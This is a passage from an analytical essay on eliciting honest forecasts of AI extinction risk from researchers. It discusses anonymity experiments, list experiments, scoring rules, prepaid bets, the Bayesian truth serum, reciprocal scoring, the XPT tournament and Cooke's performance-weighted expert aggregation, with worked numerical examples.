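The four former staff are the most interesting group because they had worked inside a lab and no longer depended on it. Their views on the path were mixed. But a sample of four people who chose to leave can't show whether knowledge, money or temperament explains the difference. Field and colleagues describe their results as a picture of current views and don't claim to have found a motive.

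### Randomising anonymity

If people adjust their answers to suit an audience, changing the audience should change the answers. Researchers can test this by recruiting company staff and randomly assigning each person's answer to appear with their name and employer or stay anonymous. This is a split-ballot experiment that varies the audience instead of the wording.

Suppose 400 people take part, 200 in each group, and 30% of the named group give extinction by 2100 a probability of 10% or more, compared with 42% of the anonymous group. The standard error of the difference is about 4.8 points, so the 12-point gap is 2.5 standard errors and unlikely to be chance. It would suggest that staff understate their worry in public. A gap of the same size in the other direction would support critics who think staff exaggerate the risk for publicity.

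People may drop out once they learn that the organisers will publish their names. If 40 of the 200 leave and 30% of the remaining 160 give a high figure, the non-response bounds put the share for the original 200 between 24% and 44%. That range includes the 42% in the anonymous group, so dropout alone could explain the difference between the groups. Organisers therefore need to record who leaves and when. They also need the anonymous group to believe the promise of anonymity, which is difficult in a small safety team where job title and years of service identify a person.

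Volunteers who agree to go public can't replace the lottery, because people who are comfortable with publication may think differently from people who aren't. The 59 safety leaders were volunteers of this kind.

### A list experiment with numbers

A list experiment hides each person's answer even from the researchers, who randomly split participants into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I use an AI coding assistant every day" and "I have worked for at least three companies". The other group sees the same four plus a sensitive one, for example "I think there is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100". Everyone reports only how many statements are true, not which ones. Because the groups are random, the harmless statements should contribute equally to both averages, and any difference estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive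 one.

Suppose 400 company researchers take part, 200 in each group. The group shown four statements agrees with 1.90 of them on average, and the group also shown the sensitive statement agrees with 2.25. The estimated share who hold the sensitive view is 2.25 − 1.90 = 0.35, or 35%. The surveyors then openly ask the group that saw only four statements about the sensitive one, and 20% agree with it. On these figures, 15% of the researchers hold the view but won't admit it.

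The margin of error is wide because the harmless statements add noise. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is √(1/200 + 1/200), or ten points, so the 95% range for the 35% runs from about 15% to 55%. The open question has a standard error of only 2.8 points. The 15-point gap between the two methods has a standard error of about 10.4 points and a 95% range of about −5 to 35 points. Because that range includes zero, the experiment hasn't shown that anybody is hiding anything.

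A list experiment would need about 1,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 15 points. That is more than the 1,386 employees of leading AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The method could work across the whole industry, but it is unlikely to work within one company's safety department.

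Careless answers can inflate the estimate. People who pick a number at random average 2 on a four-item list and 2.5 on a five-item list, and that half-point difference counts half of them as holding the sensitive view, whatever they believe. If a tenth of respondents do this and only 2% hold the sensitive view, the estimate comes out near 7%. Anyone who agrees with all four harmless statements and also holds the sensitive view must answer "five", which reveals that view. At least one harmless statement should therefore be true of few people, and another of nearly everyone.

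Neither method detects sincere bias, because a person who believes the distorted figure will give it under any conditions. Both methods also need, or at least work best with, a yes-or-no question about whether the probability is above a chosen threshold, so they can show that people understate their worry but not by how much.

### The statements of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. In his posts, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he also denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt and said that many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but soften their wording in the press.

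With enough participants, the anonymity lottery and the list experiment could test that claim, which reading more posts can't do. Staff will give higher figures anonymously than in public if Coxon is right, and lower ones if the critics are right that staff express fear for publicity.

Several colleagues supported him under their own names. Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% in his reply. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Senior people have seen more but usually also own more equity, so this fits both the theory that knowledge raises estimates and the theory that the warnings serve the share price. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he didn't know what probability he gave literal extinction but called the pace of development terrifying. Neel Nanda,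 a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the risk at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

These replies show that some well-placed people are willing to say such things. They don't show how common the view is, because colleagues who thought the risk was 0.1% had little reason to join in. Marcus rejects the forecast itself, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) he writes that Coxon is presumably in a position to describe thinking that is common, though not universal, at the two companies. It seems right to separate the two, because Coxon can report what his colleagues believe, but their beliefs could be sincere and still badly calibrated.

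Coxon also gave up his Anthropic equity. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left after four months, two months before any of it would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. His departure removes that motive, but he still holds equity in OpenAI, and the post brought him more than 115 million views. Drake Thomas, who stayed at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his equity for a 1% better chance of survival. Nobody can offer him that trade, so he gives up nothing by saying so, and Zeteo asks whether staff will act on such statements once the listing makes them rich.

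### One person, different audiences and employers

Comparing what one person says to different audiences holds knowledge and temperament fixed. Such a comparison can easily go wrong, as reports of estimates by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, show. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Amodei puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Scribner gives the same range for a "catastrophic outcome", and Axios quotes Amodei as giving a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These events differ in severity, so the figures can't be compared as they stand.

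In October 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock-market listing. The company warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and spent about 94 of roughly 300 pages on risks of all kinds, as Nolan reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the same document as playing down the danger, with existential risk mentioned only briefly. Both descriptions can be true, since a company selling shares has a legal reason to list every risk and a commercial reason to sound normal. The word "could" is compatible with a probability of 0.1% or 25%, so the prospectus gives no figure to compare with Amodei's.

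People may adjust their private remarks to suit their colleagues, so those remarks don't necessarily reveal what they really think. The company researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed said that their coworkers regularly discuss self-improving AI at work, and one added that leaders encourage it. A worried remark may earn respect in such an office and ridicule in a university department. Coxon's account of executives who are calm in public and frightened in private would still matter, but their private remarks aren't a neutral baseline.

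Changing employers alters a person's stake more sharply than changing audiences. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in June 2026 and said in September that many researchers there believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Paul Christiano, formerly head of alignment at OpenAI, joined its board the same week Coxon resigned. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die". A new board member with an interest in reassuring people would have said something less alarming. Testing whether the move affected either man's views requires his estimates for the same event from before and after it.

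The comparison also needs people who didn't move, since everyone's views may be changing. Suppose the average estimate among researchers who leave a company rises from 10% to 18% over a year, while among those who stay it rises from 10% to 15%. The common trend accounts for five of the eight points, and the other three might come from leaving. But people like Coxon quit because their worry has grown, so their views may have changed before they left. Layoffs and company closures would make a cleaner comparison, because they move people who hadn't planned to go. Even then, former staff may keep shares for years, and so still have a financial interest in the company.

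### Measured effects in other professions

Researchers in other fields have measured how a stake affects judgement by assigning the stake at random. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave students the file of a real lawsuit over a road accident and made each of them either the plaintiff or the defendant. The students then predicted the judge's award, with a bonus for coming close. Plaintiffs predicted a higher award than defendants, although both had read the same file. The gap was much smaller when students learned their role only after reading. Self-interest seems to work partly by changing how people take in the evidence, and a reward for accuracy doesn't undo that.

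Experienced professionals show the effect as well. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders on two standard risk instruments. Some believed they were working for the prosecution, others for the defence. The prosecution's experts tended to give higher risk scores, and the difference was larger on the instrument that relied more on the scorer's judgement. Estimates of extinction risk depend almost entirely on judgement, so they may be at least as vulnerable, but we can't infer the size of the effect on them from this study.

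Neither of Field's studies tests AI researchers this way, and the published accounts of ESPAI and the XPT don't describe such a test. The forensic experiment would be easy to adapt. Organisers could give AI researchers the same safety evaluation of a new model, hire a random half to advise the developer and the other half to advise a regulator, and then privately ask everyone for the probability that the model will contribute to a defined harm within a year. Because of the random assignment, neither knowledge nor self-selection could explain a gap between the two groups. The experiment would probably understate the effect of a real career, since a consultant hired for a day has much less to lose than someone whose savings are in the company's shares.

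## Rewarding honesty when the outcome cannot be observed

In that experiment, the organisers could also pay the researchers for accuracy, because whether the model contributes to the harm is settled within a year. For extinction, researchers and a few gamblers have tried loans that need not be repaid if humanity goes extinct, and prizes for predicting other people's answers.

### The quadratic score

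The quadratic score is one of the simplest proper scoring rules. A forecaster reports a probability *r*, and the organiser pays

$100 × (1 − (*o* − *r*)²),

where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the survey asks about a serious AI accident this year, and the insincere company researcher again believes 20% but would like to write 2%.

| Report | Payment if the accident happens | Payment if it doesn't | Expected payment, given the researcher's 20% |
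|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $3.96 | $99.96 | $80.76 |
| 20% | $36.00 | $96.00 | $84.00 |
| 50% | $75.00 | $75.00 | $75.00 |

Understating the risk costs $3.24 on average and overstating it costs $9. A forecaster who believes *p* and reports *r* expects to lose $100 × (*r* − *p*)², which is zero only when the report matches the belief. The researcher will still write 2% if pleasing the employer is worth more than $3.24, but the organiser can increase the expected loss to $324 by raising the top payment to $10,000.

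The quadratic score gives forecasters little incentive to be precise about small probabilities. A forecaster who believes 2% and reports 0.1% understates the risk twentyfold and expects to lose less than four cents out of $100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, list this among the problems a tournament on existential risk has to solve, since many of its answers will be below 1%. A logarithmic score is stricter. It is based on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so its penalty for missing an event grows without limit as the reported probability approaches zero.

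### When nobody is left to collect

An organiser can pay for a forecast of extinction only if humanity survives, so *o* is 0 whenever a payment is made, and the payment is $100 × (1 − *r*²). A forecaster who thinks extinction is 20% likely has an 80% chance of being paid. An honest report earns 80% of $96, or $76.80 on average, while a report of zero earns 80% of $100, or $80. For a forecaster who thinks extinction is 90% likely, an honest report earns $1.90 on average and a report of zero earns $10. Reporting zero pays best whatever the forecaster believes, because a higher *r* can only reduce the payment.

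Defining catastrophe so that some people survive, as LEAP does, reduces the problem without removing it. The forecaster may be among the dead, or the money may be worthless. If a payment after the catastrophe is worth half as much to someone who believes 20%, that person does best by reporting

(0.20 × 0.5) / (0.20 × 0.5 + 0.80) = 11%.

Someone who expects to need the money more after a catastrophe would do best by exaggerating the risk.

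Delaying the payment until 2100 weakens the incentive further. At an interest rate of 3% above inflation, $100 paid then is worth about $11 today, so the $3.24 penalty for writing 2% instead of 20% is worth only about 36 cents. Most of today's AI researchers also won't be alive to receive the money.

### Bets that pay the pessimist first

A bet on the end of the world can work if "the optimist prepays the pessimist", as the economist Bryan Caplan puts it. In January 2017, Caplan sent $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before January 1, 2030. The world hasn't ended if any biological humans are still "running around" on the Earth's surface.

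This is a loan that the borrower doesn't have to repay if the world ends. Let *p* be the probability that the world ends and *g* the amount to which $1 grows over the 13 years at the market interest rate after inflation. The borrower breaks even when (1 − *p*) × $200 equals $100 × *g*, so the break-even probability is 1 − *g*/2.

| Yearly interest above inflation | What $1 becomes in 13 years | Break-even chance that AI ends the world by 2030 |
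|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.00 | 50% |
| 2% | $1.29 | 35% |
| 4% | $1.67 | 17% |
| 5.5% | $2.01 | About 0% |

If both men could borrow and lend at 2%, the bet would suggest that Yudkowsky put the probability at 35% or more and Caplan put it at 35% or less. Caplan regards the bet mainly as a wager that interest rates will stay below 5.5%, the rate at which his $100 would have doubled. He also has to allow for the chance that Yudkowsky will fail to pay for some ordinary reason. If that chance is 10%, Caplan's break-even probability at 2% interest falls from 35% to 28%.

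Yudkowsky explained below the announcement that the bet didn't necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan had won all of his. The idea of using Caplan's winning streak to save the world began as a joke. The terms required Caplan's announcement to mention that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world not to be destroyed. Anyone who cares about influence might pay $100 for that publicity, so the 35% can't be read as Yudkowsky's probability.

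The terms of a second bet are more revealing. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports paying $250 to Greg Colbourn, who will owe $500 plus inflation on the same date in 2030. Because the money has to double in less than four years, Colbourn breaks even, even if he earns 5% interest, only if the chance of extinction by then is about 40%. The stake is still small enough that publicity alone could explain the bet.

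Caplan adds that AI pessimists should be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years if they mean what they say, and that he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. This is a fair challenge to people who are nearly certain of doom by 2030, but a poor test of everyone else. At 5% interest, someone who gives extinction a 20% chance within four years should agree to repay at most $1.52 for each dollar borrowed. That person should refuse Caplan's terms, and would have an 80% chance of having to live with any debt.

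Prepaid bets reward a well-informed minority, because a lone pessimist doesn't need anyone's agreement and gets better terms the more confident the optimists are. The method fails for small probabilities because they barely change the repayment. On a four-year loan of $1,000 at 2% interest, a borrower who sees a 0.4% chance of extinction before the loan is due breaks even by repaying $1,087, and one who sees a 3% chance breaks even at $1,116. A change of 0.7 percentage points in the interest rate would make about the same $29 difference, so nobody could tell from the repayment which probability a borrower believed.

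### The Bayesian truth serum

Another approach is to score people's answers against one another, which needs no outcome. Drazen Prelec introduced the Bayesian truth serum in 2004 for questions whose true answer nobody can check. Lehmann (2024), in a review of such methods, includes long-term forecasting and the estimation of risk among its possible uses. Respondents choose an answer and also predict what share of all respondents will choose each answer. A respondent who chooses answer *k* receives

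ln(*x*ₖ / *y*ₖ) + α × Σⱼ *x*ⱼ ln(*z*ⱼ / *x*ⱼ).

Here *x* is the actual share of respondents who chose an answer, *y* is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, *z* is the respondent's own prediction, and α is a positive weight that the organiser sets. The part before the plus sign is the information score, which is positive when an answer is more common than people predicted. The rest is the prediction score, which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

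Suppose a survey asks AI researchers whether the chance of extinction by 2100 is at least 10%, and 40% say yes. On average, those who say yes predict that 33% of respondents will say yes, and those who say no predict 21%, so the average prediction across everyone is about 25%. The information score for "yes" is ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47. The average prediction for "no" is 74% and the actual share is 60%, so its score is ln(0.60/0.74), or −0.21. "No" scores lower even though most respondents chose it, so the method doesn't simply reward people for agreeing with the crowd.

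The people who said no would have earned more by lying, but they couldn't have known that when they answered. A person's own opinion is slight evidence of how common that opinion is, which is why the worried researchers predicted a higher share of yes answers than the others did. A worried researcher expects 33% to say yes, knows that researchers who aren't worried will predict less, and so expects "yes" to be surprisingly common. A researcher who isn't worried expects 79% to say no and can reason the same way about "no", so each group expects its honest answer to score best.

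That reasoning requires a large group of respondents who start from the same assumptions and differ only in what they have since learned. Surveys of AI risk probably don't meet that condition, given how little the XPT's two groups changed their views over four months of debate.

A well-informed minority scores well if other people underestimate its size. If 5% of respondents know something alarming and answer "yes", they score 0.92 when the average prediction of that share was 2%, and −0.47 when it was 8%. The publicity that worried lab researchers received in September 2026 may well have led people to overestimate how many share their view. A sincere pessimist who realised this would expect to earn more by answering "no".

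A campaigner who wants the survey to show widespread alarm can tick "yes" and give up the bonus, and no one could tell from the scores that the answer was insincere. The method may work better on people with no cause to promote. Frank and colleagues found in 2017 that the method made answers to online surveys more honest. Lehmann suggests that simpler methods may be easier to test and use, and few respondents are likely to change their answers because of a formula they can't understand.

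### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose a simpler method in *Reciprocal Scoring*. An organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into teams that can't communicate with each other, and pays each forecaster more the closer their forecasts are to the other team's median. Each team expects the other to try carefully to get the answer right, so the best way to predict the other team's median should be to work out the right answer.

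Their own example shows how this can go wrong. Three forecasters must predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. All three could answer zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case no one can gain by changing their answer alone. The first two outcomes disappear if the others know that at least one forecaster will always do the modelling, because they can then win only by arriving at the same number. The method therefore depends on the participants' reputations as much as on the payment formula.

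The team tested it in June 2021 on questions that would soon have answers. They asked 1,284 online participants to forecast ten quantities for June 30, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures, share prices and the price of oil. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. In one, $100 bonuses went to the five people whose forecasts came closest to the outcomes. In another, the bonuses went to the five whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. Participants in the control group knew that a lottery would decide who received them.

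The accuracy score measures error in standard deviations relative to the control group's average, so lower is better. The median was −0.53 for people paid for matching outcomes, −0.52 for people paid for matching the superforecasters (reciprocal scoring) and −0.34 for the control group. The first two groups were statistically indistinguishable. On a second measure, which also considered how participants described their uncertainty, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than payment for outcomes (−0.51 against −0.61). The 17 superforecasters scored best on the main measure, at −0.87.

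The result shows that people work about as hard to predict what good forecasters will say as to predict the events themselves, at least when the same websites help with both tasks. Everybody could look up the weather and the oil price. The result doesn't show what happens on a question like extinction, where forecasters know that other capable people interpret the evidence differently.

A second study, in the summer of 2020, used a question that nobody could settle. Two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters each estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, and how the number would change if the government immediately adopted each of 13 policies or packages of policies. The teams worked separately for two weeks but ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between their estimates of lives saved in 2020 (1 means an identical order). Both teams thought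 a package of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would save the most lives, more than 40,000.

The teams agreed with each other but underestimated the death toll. Their combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020, and the country reported just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, and the toll had reached 317,000 by the end of September. Reciprocal scoring can therefore reward independent teams for making the same mistake.

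After the tournament, 19 participants answered an anonymous survey about their honesty. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and seven (37%) said they sometimes hadn't. Those seven put the average difference between belief and report at 15%. That would distort a death toll only slightly, but the forecasters had no strong reason to expect the other team to disagree with them on this question.

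### A dissenter with good evidence

Forecasters often expect disagreement about AI risk. Suppose a lab researcher has seen unreleased results and believes that the chance of extinction by 2100 is 20%, but expects the other team's median to be 3%. If the prize is $1,000 × (1 − *d*²), where *d* is the difference between the researcher's forecast and that median, the researcher would expect reporting 20% to cost $1,000 × 0.17², or about $29. The researcher therefore expects to earn the most by reporting 3%, which leaves the evidence out of the forecast.

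Karger, Monrad and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. These numbers are too optimistic for AI companies' secrets. If the team has 15 members and each has a 1% chance, the chance that all of them miss the secret is 86%. Even when one member finds it, the team's median barely moves until about half the team is persuaded.

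A campaigner who expects the other team to say 3% but reports 20% to make the published figure more alarming faces the same penalty. Losing $29 wouldn't deter someone who cares about AI policy. The payment rule therefore can't distinguish sincere dissent from advocacy, and a prize large enough to deter the campaigner from exaggerating would also deter the well-informed researcher from dissenting.

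### Incentives in the XPT

The XPT used reciprocal scoring for its forecasts of years after 2030. Hadshar explains that participants gave their own forecast of each event, separately predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say, and were scored on the accuracy of those predictions. A dissenter could therefore report a personal forecast of 20% and predict 3% for everyone else without lowering their score. But the score gave no direct reward for an honest personal forecast, so someone who privately believed 1% could also report 20% without lowering their score.

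*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* says the organisers also gave bonuses to participants who predicted others' forecasts well and wrote persuasive explanations of their own. In the discussion below the announcement, one reader pointed out that 51% of the experts still dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A participant who stayed mentioned the money and a sense of commitment, while another said they lost motivation because everything took longer than expected.

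In both groups, the people who were best at predicting others gave lower estimates of risk. Hadshar compares the median forecasts of the top fifth of each group with those of the whole group:

| Caused by AI by 2100 | All superforecasters (88) | Top fifth of superforecasters (16) | All AI experts (about 30) | Top fifth of AI experts (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
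| Extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

Counting only the top fifth of each group shrinks the gap between their extinction estimates from a factor of eight to less than three, mostly because the experts' estimate falls. But the experts' top fifth is five people, so its median is one person's answer. If that person had answered 1%, the gap would have been a factor of eleven.

### Why better predictors might give lower estimates

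If predicting other people well is a sign of good judgement, the low figures deserve extra weight. Hadshar says there is evidence that people who do this well also predict near-term events more accurately, though nobody knows whether this holds for distant ones. However, the Forecasting Research Institute found that XPT participants' accuracy on the questions that had resolved by 2025 had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk. If general forecasting skill led people to give low estimates, the more accurate participants should have given lower ones, unless the resolved questions were too few or too easy to reveal that skill.

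Familiarity may also explain the high scores. The superforecasters scored better overall because they were better at predicting one another, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have discussed forecasts together for years, so a high score may mean that someone knows how the other members think. Familiarity explains the difference between the groups better than it explains why the experts who predicted others well also gave lower estimates.

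People also tend to assume that others think as they do, which could produce the whole pattern without any difference in skill. Suppose two participants each predict that everyone shares their own estimate of the risk of AI extinction by 2100, which is 0.1% for one and 20% for the other. The groups' actual medians were 0.38% and 3%, so the squared errors in percentage points add up to about 8.5 for the first participant and 674 for the second. The first looks like a far better judge of other people, even though both only repeated their own estimates.

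The size of this effect depends on the scoring scale. On a scale of factors of ten, the first participant's guesses miss by a total of 2.1 and the second's by 2.5, a much smaller gap. A ranking that stayed the same on both scales would be harder to dismiss as an effect of the scoring.

Some of the XPT's findings support this explanation. Karger and colleagues report in their 2025 paper on the tournament that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. The link between predicting others well and giving low estimates also held for every source of risk, and people who gave high figures for AI tended to give high figures for pandemics and nuclear war. Pessimists who assume that others share their pessimism would produce this link on every topic, but sound judgement would also produce it if pessimism were usually a mistake.

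The organisers could test the effect of this habit by comparing participants who gave similar estimates. Among people who all put AI extinction near 3%, for example, some will have predicted the superforecasters' 0.38% closely and others will have guessed 3% for them too. If the better predictors are also more accurate on questions that resolve in 2030, predicting others well would be a sign of skill. If they aren't, a high score for predicting others would be no reason to prefer the lower estimates.

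## Scoring and weighting experts by questions with known answers

Asking experts about things in their own field that the analyst can check is a more direct test of good judgement than asking them to predict other people's forecasts, which is at best an indirect one. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known method of this kind, the Classical Model, in the late 1980s.

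The experts answer two sets of questions. The target questions are the ones the study aims to answer, and usually nobody can settle them in time. The seed questions have answers that the analyst knows or soon will, but the experts don't. In performance weighting, the analyst scores the experts on the seed questions and gives the better scorers more weight in the combined answer to the target questions. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) lists uses including nuclear safety, ice sheets, food-borne disease and the long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

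### Counting where the true answers fall

One seed question in a US study of food-borne illness asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for Salmonella in 2016. Experts in such a study give three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. An expert might say 50, 180 and 600. The true number was 200, between the second and third values.

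The three values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If an expert is calibrated, about 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the two middle ones and 5% in the highest. With 20 seeds, that means 1, 9, 9 and 1 on average. The analyst counts the true answers in each interval and measures how far the counts are from those expected:

T = 2N × Σₖ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ / *p*ₖ).

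Here N is the number of seed questions, *s*ₖ is the share of true answers that fell in interval *k*, and *p*ₖ is the expected share. Intervals with no true answers add nothing to the sum. The sum is the relative information between the two sets of shares, which is zero when they match and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds T, which is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would produce counts at least this far from the expected ones.

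For counts of 2, 8, 9 and 1, the calculation is

T = 2 × [2 ln(2/1) + 8 ln(8/9) + 9 ln(9/9) + 1 ln(1/1)] = 0.89,

which gives a score of 0.83. The table sets this invented expert, A, beside three others.

| Expert | Counts in the four intervals | T | Calibration score | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 | None visible |
| B | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20.4 | 0.0001 | Overconfidence: half the true answers lie outside ranges meant to hold 90% |
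| C | 0, 10, 10, 0 | 4.2 | 0.24 | Perhaps slightly too cautious |
| D | 0, 0, 18, 2 | 27.7 | 0.000004 | Guesses that are always too low |

A score of 0.83 doesn't mean that A is 83% accurate. Perfectly calibrated experts would average about 0.5 over many seed questions, and one of them would often score as low as 0.24 by chance. The gap between A's and C's scores is therefore weak evidence that A is the better judge. B's score is strong evidence of overconfidence.

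Short lists of seed questions, whose answers are known, reveal only severe miscalibration. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, considers an expert so overconfident that only 60% of true answers fall inside ranges meant to hold 90%. This expert has a 24% chance of outscoring a perfectly calibrated one on five seed questions and a 14% chance on ten. About 20 questions are enough to tell the two apart reliably. For a less overconfident expert, whose ranges hold 80% of true answers, even 50 are not enough. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a stricter calculation by Bolger and Rowe, who found that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

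Serious miscalibration is common among experts, though. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 professional studies were statistically accurate. In the same studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically several hundred thousand times the worst expert's.

### From scores to a combined forecast

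Calibration alone would reward vagueness, as with the resident who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning. The Classical Model therefore also gives each expert an information score. For each seed, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's values and the true answer, extends it by 10% at each end, and calculates

I = Σₖ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ / *r*ₖ),

where *r*ₖ is the fraction of the range that interval *k* takes up. An expert who spreads probability evenly over the whole range scores zero, and one who packs 90% of it into a narrow band scores high. The analyst then averages I over the seeds.

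If the range runs from 0 to 100 and A answers 20, 40 and 70, the intervals take up 20%, 20%, 30% and 30% of the range, so I is 0.39. B answers 35, 40 and 45 and scores 1.76. C answers 10, 40 and 80 and scores 0.13. For simplicity, I assume these scores are the experts' averages over all the seed questions.

An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, provided that the calibration score reaches a cut-off. Below the cut-off, the weight is zero.

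| Expert | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight with a cut-off of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 91% |
| B | 0.0001 | 1.76 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| C | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 9% |

Calibration scores differ by factors of thousands, while information scores differ by factors of a few, so B's narrow ranges can't make up for overconfidence. Even without a cut-off, B's weight would be below 0.1%.

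The analyst usually tries several cut-offs, scores each resulting combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the cut-off whose combination has the highest product of calibration and information scores. This tends to give one or two experts nearly all the weight.

The combined forecast is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities. If A gives a 5% chance that some harm will exceed a certain level and C gives 20%, the combined chance is 0.91 × 5% + 0.09 × 20%, or about 6.3%. If B gives 1% and all three experts have equal weights, the combined chance is 8.7%.

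It is a mistake to average the values that experts state instead of averaging their probabilities. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, a range that both experts think very unlikely. On the Salmonella question, the average of 48 experts' medians was 533. Averaging their probabilities gave a distribution with a median close to the true value of 200, with or without performance weights.

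### Whether the weights help on new questions

Performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 early studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains that this is weak evidence because analysts tested the weights on the same seed questions they had used to set them, with the same score. A proper test uses questions that played no part in setting the weights. The target questions would be ideal, but their answers seldom become known, so researchers calculate weights from some of the seed questions and test them on the rest.

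In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) tested whether the advantage would hold by removing one seed question at a time, calculating the weights from the rest and predicting the answer to the missing one. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance.

Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, replied that removing one seed question at a time favours the experts who answered it badly. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and the coin has so far landed on each side equally often, so the two deserve equal weight. Removing one tails from the record makes the first expert look four times as credible as the second. The combined forecast for the removed toss then moves from 50% to 68% heads, although that toss was tails. Removing a heads has the opposite effect, so every forecast moves away from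 the actual result.

Cooke instead split the seeds of 13 studies in half and used each half to predict the other. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014), in *The effect of the number of seed variables on the performance*, later tried every possible split. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, preferred to calculate weights from 80% of the seeds, which with ten seeds means training on eight and testing on two, in all 45 possible ways. The table gives the size of the gain as the typical ratio between the two methods' scores, where each score is calibration times information.

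| Test | Performance weights did better in | Typical ratio to equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen, one seed removed | 9 of 14 studies | Not available |
| Cooke, seeds split in half | 20 of 26 runs | Not available |
| Eggstaff and colleagues, all splits | 45 of 62 studies | 2.46 |
| Colson and Cooke, 80% of seeds | 26 of 33 studies | 1.44 |
| Cooke and colleagues, 80% of seeds | 42 of 49 studies | 1.63 |

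If the methods were equally good, 26 or more wins in 33 studies would happen about one time in a thousand. Cooke invented the method and wrote or co-wrote three of these five tests, so other people's results matter, and they are more mixed. Lin and Cheng ran two analyses that removed one seed question at a time. They found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies but no significant advantage across 40.

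Performance weights did better overall than equal weights in the 49 studies because their combined ranges were much narrower, even though their calibration was slightly worse. The average calibration score on new questions was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. Clemen had found the same trade-off. Whether it is worth making depends on the decision, since someone planning for a rare disaster may prefer a wider, better-calibrated range to a narrower one.

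Seed questions improve single best guesses only modestly. Cooke and colleagues compared three ways of predicting 570 known quantities. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as using the median of the performance-weighted combination, and 1.46 times as large as using the median of the equally weighted combination. Together, these ratios imply that equal weights had errors only about 13% larger than performance weights. Most of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges and combining them properly, which doesn't require seed questions.

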